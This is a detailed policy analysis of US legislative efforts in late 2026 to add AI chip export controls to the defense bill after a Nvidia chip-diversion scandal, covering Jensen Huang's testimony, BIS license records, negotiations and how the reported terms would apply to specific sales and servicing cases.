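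In late November 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments were still investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips had illegally sent them on to China. The suspicions about Megaspeed strengthen the case for some of the chip bills more than others. Chips in unopened boxes cannot respond to a location check, so the tracking in the Chip Security Act might have alerted Nvidia before an inspector visited. The Remote Access Security Act would cover the other part of Megaspeed's business, renting computing power to Chinese companies. The AI OVERWATCH Act mainly concerns sales that BIS licenses and would probably have done little about chips that a Singapore company bought for Malaysia. The MATCH Act is unrelated to the case.

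### Johnson's statement and the plans for the defense bill

On the day Huang resigned, Johnson told reporters at the Capitol that he was "in favor of limiting those exports" and saw "a developing consensus in Congress that is an important position to take." He added that it made sense "in the light of recent developments" and "might change a few minds around here" (Morgan, 2026, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*, Reuters).

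Johnson named no bill and did not promise to put anything in the NDAA. "So we'll see where that goes," he said. The January rule already limited H200 exports, so he could have meant a law that kept existing policy or one that stopped H200 sales. His statement fell far short of what conservative groups had requested in August, when they asked him to make sure the final defense bill included three specific measures. It still mattered because the speaker has influence over the final bill.

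An anonymous Senate aide told Reuters that congressional Republicans were keen to attach new limits on AI chip exports to the NDAA. One aide's account is good evidence that some members wanted this, but not that the four leaders who would negotiate the bill had agreed to it.

Between November 9 and 12, members also issued statements urging colleagues to pass at least four chip bills: the three in Roger Wicker's July package and the Remote Access Security Act.

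Mast pressed Huang to testify. He told reporters on November 12 that congressional staff had spoken with Nvidia the night before about a date and place, and that he expected Huang to appear within about a week. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told Reuters that Congress could still subpoena Huang after his resignation. Huang sat for a closed-door interview on December 1, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

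### Pressure on Howard Lutnick

As commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick was responsible for BIS, and a growing number of lawmakers blamed him for weak enforcement. They criticized the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, presumably the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American goods. They also questioned whether the government was properly overseeing Nvidia's exports. By November 12, senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters.

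He was still in office on November 18, when the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which does not handle export controls, joined the congressional response. The committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed* announced letters from its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, to Lutnick, Kessler and Kress. Guthrie told Nvidia that the reports raised questions about its compliance with export law and its internal security.

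Commerce also tightened its own policy. Its rule on large rentals of computing power took effect on November 19, and by the end of the month the department had restricted seven Asian companies, according to Nash.

Distrust of Lutnick's Commerce Department strengthened the argument for writing limits into law. But it also drew attention to how many decisions the bills left to the same department. The main exception was the ban on top Blackwell chips.

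### The license records

On November 19, Mast used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS records on applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The government normally keeps such records confidential, but the act requires Commerce to give them to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks's office cited that power when he and Elizabeth Warren demanded information on planned chip sales to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls Mast's release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

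The records cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips in that period. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, by May 11, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may still have been under review.

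EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives figures for the larger buyers. The table combines these figures by parent company.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000 |
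| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | – |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | – |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

Other approvals account for the remaining 308,000 or so. The total is close to Khawam's estimate that the January rule would allow nearly 900,000 H200s, but the total also includes AMD chips, which have a separate allowance.

The committee stressed that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. The department added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS could not have considered those listings, but it could have assessed the companies' military links itself.

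Mast also objected that Nvidia had proposed to rely on two companies, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, in its sales to China. The committee's press release refers to "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

The disclosure best supported the case for the AI OVERWATCH Act. Congress could already request license records, but the public learned of these approvals more than six months after the date on the tables. The bill's notice period would have let two committees see each application before BIS approved it, and its certification requirement would have made officials vouch for buyers such as Tencent. The records show that BIS was willing to approve sales on a scale that many members of Congress wanted to prevent.

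### How many chips Nvidia sold

The records do not show how many chips reached China. BIS marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia later sold much less than BIS had approved.

Nvidia had shipped its first H200 chips to China by late August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). These sales made up less than 1 percent of the company's data center revenue for the quarter that ended in July, or less than $890 million of the $89 billion total reported in iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips.

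Sales grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported. If an H200 sold for around $30,000, the two quarters' sales would amount to roughly 110,000 chips at most, or about an eighth of the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved.

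The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was still restricting H200 imports. Reuters reported in early November that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong while it withheld approval for large shipments. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had booked all those chips as sales in the latest quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 for each, far below the normal price. Reuters' figure is also higher than the number of Nvidia chips in the May records, which was at most about 580,000. BIS may have approved more later, or the estimate may be too high.

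Kress told investors on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

H200 sales to China were small largely by Beijing's choice. If China had opened its market, existing American approvals would have let in hundreds of thousands of chips. Opponents of the bills could point to the small sales as evidence that the H200 policy had done little to help Chinese AI. Sales are the better measure of how much computing power China had gained from the policy so far, but they understate what the policy allowed, so the approvals are a better guide to that.

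### The elections and the calendar

Democrats won control of the House on November 3. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, expected the result to end Republican hopes for a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Republicans had planned to use one for the extra $350 billion the Pentagon wanted. The Democrat likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee, presumably Adam Smith, was talking about capping defense spending at $1 trillion, about $150 billion less than the House and Senate defense bills each supported.

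When Johnson made his statement on November 12, the old Congress had 52 days left, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, before it ended on January 3, 2027. Any bill it did not pass would expire, as an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act had two years before. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills and win new committee votes.

This made the NDAA the most realistic way to enact the chip measures in 2026. Congress could negotiate and pass it in a month, as it did in 2025. But the Senate had little time to debate its own version first, so the chip provisions would probably depend on private talks.

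Republicans had good reason to finish the bill before they lost the House. Smith could bargain harder because, if the talks failed, he would probably lead the House committee that wrote the next bill. But if Democrats waited, they would have to explain any lapse in military bonuses and special pay.

Delay posed less risk to the chip bills in the House than in the Senate. Mast would lose his chairmanship in January, but Meeks, the Democrat next in line, had cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act. A new House could pass the bills again, but they could still face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House.

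### What the scandal changed

The bills had substantial support before the affair became public. House committees had approved all four by wide margins, and Wicker had put three in his July package. Mast and Crawford had already called for closing loopholes in the controls in April, after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, warning that China was using smuggling and remote access to catch up in AI, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026).

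The change in Johnson's position was more important. It is not known whether he had privately opposed the measures before, but in July House leaders had passed a defense bill without them. After November 12, he would have had to explain a final bill with no limits on chip exports.

Nvidia's position changed less than it first appeared to. Huang returned after only 11 days with the president's public support, although Cheung had expected his departure to weaken the company's influence in Washington and give the bills more momentum. His reinstatement prompted new demands for tighter controls, including calls from members of both parties to pass the Chip Security Act, according to Nash. It also showed that Trump still trusted Huang, who had persuaded him to allow H200 sales.

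The scandal made the chip provisions harder to drop quietly. In 2025, negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act without anyone publicly taking responsibility. A year later, reporters were following Nvidia's lobbying closely, and Mast had published the names of the Chinese buyers. But the scandal did not settle the dispute over the Iran war or the size of the defense budget, which had kept Wicker's package from reaching the Senate floor, and it did not win the negotiators Tim Scott's consent as Banking Committee chairman.

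## December 2026: hearings, committee approval and the president's position

On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defense bill, reportedly giving negotiators the last consent they needed. Jensen Huang testified before Scott's committee that morning, two days after two House committees had questioned him in private. As of December 8, there was no sign that negotiators had released a final text or that President Trump had said whether he would sign a defense bill containing the chip measures.

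### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On November 30, a week after reinstating Huang, Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. Customers could show the software's results to BIS in an audit.

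The software is free, and Nvidia introduced it in 2025 partly to help customers monitor the health of their chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Supporters of the Chip Security Act had proposed a similar method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Checks with that margin of error might not distinguish Singapore from Johor, in Malaysia, but they could distinguish Malaysia from China.

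Nvidia's requirement was much narrower than the one in the Chip Security Act, which would cover every kind of customer. The software covered just over 100,000 data center chips at the time. Nvidia gave no start date for its requirement and could drop it at any time.

The announcement still weakened one argument against the bill. In September a trade association whose members include Nvidia had warned Congress that foreign customers would lose trust in American chips if they even suspected more government control. Now Nvidia itself was imposing tracking on some of those customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approved for chips. He was more worried that Commerce's November licensing rule would end up "vilifying an entire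 region".

Nvidia also softened its position on legislation. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and how many. It supported a law to back up Commerce's new remote access rule but did not endorse any of the three bills by name. It also said it had "always supported first and best access" to its chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. A year earlier it had fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers that access by law.

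### Huang's interview with the House committees

The chairs and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP questioned Huang under oath on December 1. That evening Brian Mast's Republican staff published a summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). According to the summary, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from those sales, how it had vetted Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and checking customers. The committees interviewed Teter the next day.

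Huang had claimed in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, and he called it a "complex problem". When members repeatedly asked whether he stood by his earlier statement, he referred to Nvidia's compliance procedures. In its heading for this part, the committee wrote that he finally admitted diversion exists, which slightly overstates his answers.

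He also said he did not know that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, and that he would defer to the government on military uses of his technology. Under the January H200 rule, however, Nvidia itself has to certify that its sales are not for military purposes.

The two chairmen released the full transcript on December 4. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang testified that he would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale was legal, and agreed that advanced chip sales needed strong licensing rules. The chairmen criticized the first answer as showing no concern for human rights. It also helped their case for a statute, since it meant that Nvidia would sell whatever the law allowed. They called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end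 of the year.

Both committees' accounts are selective. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, had already said on the night of Huang's interview that Huang was "very naive" about China and that his testimony was hard to believe, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Huang's transcript is now public, so readers can check the chairmen's summaries against his full answers. The chairmen released Teter's transcript on December 7, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

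### Scott's endorsement

As chairman of the Senate committee responsible for export controls, Scott could by custom keep the bills out of the final text. The armed services leaders had more reason than usual to respect that custom in December, because Congress would end on January 3 and an angry chairman's objections could have used up several of the remaining days. Only Scott's consent was in doubt, since Mast, his counterpart in the House, had written one of the three bills and moved the other two through his committee.

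Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott had "for the first time signaled his support" on December 3. There is no known explanation from Scott for why he waited. The evidence that he was reluctant is mostly his inaction. In July it was unclear whether he would accept the three bills, and the Remote Access Security Act had been before his committee since the House passed it in January. He may have been deferring to the White House, which reportedly opposed the three bills in August, or protecting his committee's right to write its own legislation. He had allowed an earlier chip measure through, since he could have objected when the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its defense bill by unanimous consent in October 2025.

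The Huang scandal made it harder for Scott to hold out. On November 12, the day Huang resigned, Scott wrote to Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking them to testify on December 3. He threatened to use "all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. Several members of his committee also backed the legislation, including Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the MATCH Act, and Dave McCormick, who wrote the language on remote access. If Scott had refused, he would have been at odds with three Republicans on his committee and its senior Democrat during a nationally televised hearing.

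Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that Scott "signed off" on attaching the bills and was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. This goes further than Politico's report, because a chairman can publicly support bills while his staff still argues over their wording.

### The Senate hearing

Huang had already agreed to testify when Nvidia reinstated him, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. His return annoyed senators in both parties. Relying on advice from senior government officials, Nvidia's board had said that he posed no risk to national security. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked, "Based on what?" The Senate Banking Committee's hearing notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, lists Huang as the only witness. Lutnick did not join him, although Scott had asked both men to testify.

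Huang was more direct about smuggling than he had been two days earlier. He acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, Faisal reported. Banks then challenged him, saying Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, and pressure him to abandon it. Banks asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

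Faisal's account does not make clear which comment Huang meant or what he had said he supported. Banks's question implies that Huang had spoken in favor of export limits, which would fit Nvidia's announcement three days earlier. But Nvidia had specifically endorsed only legislation on remote access, and as recently as September it had reportedly lobbied the White House to get the three bills removed or softened. By December, supporting limits would have cost the company less because it had stopped shipping the H200 to China and had told investors not to expect revenue there.

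That evening Banks went further on television, accusing Huang of dismissing warnings about national security (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). Huang had never hidden his wish to sell more chips to China, but his admission in December does not establish whether he knew about smuggling when he denied it in 2025.

At the hearing, Warren summarized the three bills, saying that the United States should not send China chips or the equipment to make them, and that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

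Banks later called it the most bipartisan hearing he had ever taken part in, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Speaking at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, he also said that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. But in the forum's survey, only 57 percent supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips, while 36 percent opposed them. Banks was probably thinking of another result, in which 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to prioritize denying China a military advantage over letting American firms sell abroad.

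### The move to compel Lutnick's testimony

Senators had voted by December 4 to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a December 17 hearing about Nvidia chips in China, according to a headline that accompanied Faisal's article. Scott had threatened a subpoena in November, so the vote was presumably in his committee, although the headline attributes it to the Senate. The vote count is not known.

Senators had questions for Lutnick that Huang could not answer. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action on chips three times while Lutnick delayed it. According to the Washington Examiner's summary of Axios's reporting, Lutnick was the only cabinet member to resist a crackdown on banned Nvidia chips reaching Chinese AI companies through other countries. Another Axios report alleged that Lutnick had known about Huang's relationship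 with Alice Huang and still approved chip sales to Chinese buyers. Caputo and Curi relied on unnamed sources, and Lutnick's sworn testimony could help confirm or disprove their account.

The hearing would probably come too late to affect the text of the chip provisions. The Senate gave final approval to the fiscal 2026 defense bill on December 17, 2025. Lutnick's answers would matter more for how Commerce used its powers afterward, because the bills would leave most of the detailed rules to him and his department.

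### Who had agreed

According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders, whom he does not name, had agreed to include the measures before Scott did. The public record shows where some of the main figures stood in early December, but it contains little about the positions of several people whose agreement the bill needed.

| Leader | Role | Public position on the chip bills |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | House speaker | Favored limits on chip exports on November 12, without naming a bill |
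| John Thune | Senate majority leader | No known endorsement |
| Roger Wicker | Senate Armed Services chairman | Planned to include all three bills in his July package |
| Mike Rogers | House Armed Services chairman | No known endorsement |
| Brian Mast | House Foreign Affairs chairman | Sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act and called for export control legislation by the end of the year |
| Elizabeth Warren | Senior Democrat, Senate Banking | Backed all three bills |
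| Chuck Schumer | Senate Democratic leader | Cosponsored the MATCH Act and demanded votes on the chip bills |
| Gregory Meeks | Senior Democrat, House Foreign Affairs | Cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Jack Reed and Adam Smith | Senior Democrats, Senate and House Armed Services | No known endorsement |

Three of the Big Four, the armed services leaders who write the final text, had no known public position on the chip bills. Faisal's report implies that Rogers, at least, had accepted them, since he was the House Republicans' only chief negotiator. Thune probably agreed privately, since he and Johnson had to be willing to schedule votes on the final text. In July, Reed had objected to the overall budget, not to the chip bills.

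### What the White House wanted

The administration's statements left its position on the bills unclear. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government did not need further restrictions on older Nvidia chips going to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His remark did not address the newer Blackwell chips, which the defense bill would ban for at least 18 months. But it conflicted with the plan to give Congress 30 days to review licenses for other advanced chips.

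Vice President JD Vance told reporters on November 25 that he expected Nvidia to be "a partner" in keeping its technology from the wrong people. Gooding reported in *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales* that Vance saw the scandal as a chance for the company to focus on complying with existing controls. Vance did not ask Congress for new controls in those remarks. On November 24, Trump had said he could pardon Huang but did not think it necessary.

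If Caputo and Curi's sources were right, Trump was more willing than Lutnick to restrict chips. That would make him less likely to fight the bills, though approving a crackdown he could later reverse doesn't mean he would accept a limit set by Congress.

### The president's options

Trump's easiest way to stop the chip provisions was to press the negotiators before they released the text, as the White House had done with the GAIN AI Act. After that, he would have to veto the whole bill to stop them.

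Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not expect a veto, arguing in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wanted more defense spending and money for the Iran war, and would have to sign almost anything attached to the defense bill. The NDAA does not itself provide money, so Trump could veto it without cutting off funds for the war. He also vetoed a defense bill in December 2020. Still, West is probably right that Trump would be reluctant to reject the whole bill over chips.

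Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. His estimate appeared on the day of Scott's endorsement, so he probably had not taken it into account.

Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The House passed its own version in July by 216 to 212, 70 votes short of two-thirds of those voting. Most Democrats opposed that version because of the Iran war. Adam Smith said that by backing anything on defense, members were "de facto supporting this war" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

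Final defense bills usually pass by wider margins. The fiscal 2026 agreement passed 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, above the two-thirds needed to override a veto in each chamber. An override in 2026 would depend on whether the negotiators had satisfied enough Democrats on the war and on how many Republicans would vote against Trump after a veto. Many Republicans did so in the 2020 dispute, when the House overrode his veto 322 to 87 on December 28 and the Senate followed 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021.

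Trump could also leave the bill unsigned. It would then become law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress was still in session. He had vowed not to sign any other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, the voter eligibility measure that House leaders had attached to their defense bill. Even if he kept that vow and the final text left the measure out, the defense bill could still become law. But if the bill reached him after December 22, the ten days would run past the end of that Congress on January 3. He could then kill it by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

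### Status on December 8

Faisal wrote on Friday, December 4, that the negotiators could release the text that week. Over the weekend, Banks said the export controls were already "baked into" the defense bill and urged the Senate to pass it without delay. Scott was more cautious on December 7. He told Fox News that the three bills could accompany the next legislation Congress passed and the president signed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). He also wanted Nvidia's board to testify.

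On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed only the House version of the bill. This is weak evidence because the committee may not update the page promptly, but there were also no reports of a final vote in either chamber or a signature. The previous year, Trump signed the bill on December 18, less than two weeks after negotiators released their text. At a similar pace, a text released by December 10 would reach him before December 22.

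## What survived the negotiations

All three bills in Roger Wicker's July amendment remained in the defense package in early December 2026, though in milder forms than their sponsors first proposed. The package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for weaker AI chips. It would also require companies to track the AI chips they export, and give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

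These terms come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Faisal summarized on December 4. Negotiators had not published the text as of December 8, so the final wording could differ, especially in its definitions and exceptions.

### The terms at each stage

| Provision | As introduced | July amendment | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Blackwell-class chips for China | None in the House bill, no end date in the Senate bill | 18 months | At least 18 months |
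| Licenses for weaker AI chips, such as the H200 | 30 days' notice to Congress; the House bill let it block a sale by joint resolution | Commerce certifies to Congress that sales meet set conditions | 30 days for Congress to block a license |
| Remote access | Separate bill letting Commerce require licenses | Commerce certifies that sales will not help unauthorized remote users | Language from Dave McCormick on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |
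| Tracking exported chips | Location verification for every covered chip | Tracking of AI chips abroad | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Reportedly the Senate bill's version | 150 days |
| Servicing restricted machines in China | Denial of licenses if an ally did not match US controls | Reportedly the Senate bill's version | License required |

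The ban's 18-month limit dates from July, not from the final talks. A news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office called it a cut from two years. Industry lobbying in September apparently did not shorten the ban again.

The 30-day window probably gives Congress less power to block a license than it appears to. In the 1983 case *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the attempt. Congress would therefore need to pass a joint resolution to stop a license, and would probably need the votes to override a veto. It is unclear whether the negotiators restored the fast-track procedure from Brian Mast's original bill.

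The negotiators settled on a tracking provision close to the House version, so a company might comply by counting its chips from time to time.

The MATCH Act terms combine the two chambers' approaches. The 150 days come from the bills as introduced, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee had allowed 240. The softer treatment of servicing resembles the House committee's text, which required a license but did not require Commerce to deny one.

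### The separate Remote Access Security Act

The three bills in the package did not include the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January. As of early December there was no sign that the Senate had acted on it, and it would expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passed it first.

Part of the House bill's purpose survived in McCormick's language, which Faisal describes as a piece of the AI OVERWATCH Act aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. The House bill could also cover users from any other foreign country and chips inside the United States. It is not known whether McCormick borrowed the bill's wording, or whether his language requires or only permits Commerce to restrict rentals.

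### A Blackwell sale to China

Suppose Nvidia applies in February 2027 to sell 10,000 B200s to Alibaba for a data center in China. A B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, above the January rule's limit of 21,000, so BIS would almost certainly refuse. But Trump could have BIS make an exception, for example as part of a trade deal with Xi Jinping.

Under the package, BIS would have to refuse chip exports to Alibaba until the ban expired. Trump could not offer China the chips before then unless Congress changed the law. BIS would refuse Nvidia in February 2027 with or without the ban, so the ban matters mainly if the president changes his mind.

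The ban might also cover weaker chips, because the April bill extended it to new chips as powerful as an H200. The reported December terms mention only Blackwell-class chips. If the negotiators dropped the clause on new chips, Nvidia could develop another chip for China just under the limit.

### An H200 sale to China

Nvidia could resume H200 sales and apply to ship 40,000 of the chips to Tencent, for example. Current rules would allow the shipment if Nvidia met the conditions in the January rule and BIS approved the application.

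Under the package, BIS would review the application the same way and then send it to Congress. If officials were ready to approve the sale on March 1, 2027, they would have to wait until March 31. Congress could try to pass a resolution in the meantime, but members would more likely question officials about Tencent's alleged military ties.

Thirty days would modestly lengthen a slow process. An Nvidia spokesperson said in November that the review and licensing of its H200 shipments had "spanned more than half a year", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

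Two committees could also study the license files in half a year. The records that Mast published covered only 21 applications, with an average of about 42,000 approved chips in each. A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the records showed a "long track record of transparency with Congress", but the package would give the committees such information before BIS issued a license.

The delay could be much longer if the final text keeps the April bill's provision freezing licenses until the administration delivers its AI strategy. The July summary from Senator Jim Banks's office included the strategy but did not mention the freeze.

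### Renting Blackwells in Malaysia

Before November 2026, a deal for ByteDance to rent 1,000 B200s from a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent would not have needed a license.

The November rule gives BIS two grounds for requiring a license. Malaysia is one of the five countries the rule treats as diversion risks. The rental of 1,000 B200s is also too large to be exempt, since the chips have a combined total processing performance of about 36 million, three times the limit for Chinese customers. BIS would review the license application case by case and could approve it.

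The details of the deal would affect which requirements apply:

- If the chips were already in Malaysia, the cloud company would need a license before starting the rental. This holds even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster.
- If ByteDance was already renting the chips before November 19, the cloud company would have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
- If an American company such as Microsoft owned the data center, its supplier could send chips to Malaysia without the country license but would still need one for a rental this large.
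- If ByteDance rented only 300 B200s, the rental would fall below the limit, but the Malaysian company's supplier would still need a license to send it the chips.

McCormick's language would probably not change the result in early 2027. Its main effect could be to strengthen the rule's legal basis. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud access without fully reversing it. A statute could settle the question. If it also ordered BIS to control rentals, a later administration could not drop the restrictions on its own.

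Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that remote access "has been curtailed", PBS News reported. That is true of large rentals, but BIS can still approve them. Unless McCormick's language forbids such approvals, the package could require BIS to block the sale of a Blackwell chip to ByteDance in China but still let the agency approve ByteDance's rental of the same chip in Malaysia.

### ASML servicing a machine in China

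Under current rules, if a laser wears out on an ASML immersion machine at SMIC's 28-nanometer factory in Shanghai, ASML's engineers can replace it, though ASML may need a license for the part.

If Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, the date he signed the previous one, the Dutch government would have until May 17, 2027, to match American controls. Faisal does not mention the extension of up to 90 days that the Senate bill allowed. Until the deadline, ASML could probably keep servicing the machine.

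If the Dutch did not match the controls, ASML would need a license from Commerce to replace the laser. The April bill would have required Commerce to deny the license, but the December terms would let Commerce grant it, so SMIC's machine could keep running.

The value of this concession to ASML depends on how BIS reviews the applications. A presumption of denial would come close to the ban the sponsors originally wanted. If BIS routinely approved maintenance, ASML's immersion machines in China could keep running, though ASML would have to wait for permission before repairing one.

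The change does little to address the Dutch government's main objection, because ASML would still need American permission to repair a Dutch machine in China. But the Dutch government could now argue for particular repairs, and a US administration that wanted good relations with the Netherlands could approve them.

### What Nvidia and ASML could lose

Nvidia, which has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in the October quarter. At that rate, 18 months of sales would bring in $14.4 billion, less than a seventh of its data center revenue in the October quarter alone. The package would still allow those sales after the wait for Congress.

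The ban would therefore cost Nvidia little compared with its own forecast. Nvidia would lose the chance that Trump would let it sell Blackwells to China before mid-2028. That chance could be worth a lot, but only if Beijing, which had restricted imports of the H200, let Chinese companies buy the chips.

Limits on rentals could have a larger immediate effect. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was to cost more than $2.5 billion, slightly above Nvidia's total China sales in the October quarter. Nvidia would not have received all of that money, but the project shows how much Chinese demand can reach it through data centers abroad. The November rule already puts this business at risk, so the defense bill would account for only part of any loss.

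ASML has more to lose in the short term because it still expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue. The package would probably not eliminate all of that revenue. The countrywide control in earlier versions covered immersion machines but not every older lithography machine, and the December terms would let ASML keep some of its servicing income. Its losses would depend on how many of its Chinese customers are on the American list of restricted factories and how many machines those customers buy before the controls take effect.

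Faisal names Tokyo Electron alongside ASML as a company whose equipment the package would restrict. This does not show whether the negotiators restored the countrywide control on cryogenic etchers that the House committee had removed, because Tokyo Electron could lose sales to the listed factories even without that control.

### When the 18 months end

If the ban took effect on December 18, 2026, it would expire on June 18, 2028, while Trump was still president. Nvidia would then still need a license to sell Blackwell chips to China, and BIS would apply whatever regulation was in force at the time. If the presumption of denial was still in place, BIS would continue to refuse most applications, but the president could again tell it to change the policy.

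By then Nvidia would probably be selling chips more powerful than Blackwell, and Chinese companies would want those too. The ban in the April bill depended on a chip's performance, so it would also have covered newer generations. If the negotiators kept that approach, the administration could license Nvidia's best chips of 2028, not just Blackwells, once the ban ended.

Faisal writes that the ban would last "at least" 18 months. He does not say whether the bill would let officials extend it, and Banks's July summary gives 18 months without mentioning an extension. If only Congress can extend the ban, supporters who want to avoid a gap would need to put an extension in the fiscal 2028 NDAA, which Congress will work on during 2027, or pass a separate law. The NDAA usually becomes law in the last months of the year, so the fiscal 2029 bill would probably come about six months after the ban expired.

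It is also unclear whether the 30-day review would continue after the ban. If it did, Congress would at least get notice before BIS approved the first Blackwell sale. The reported terms give no end date for the rules on tracking or chipmaking equipment.

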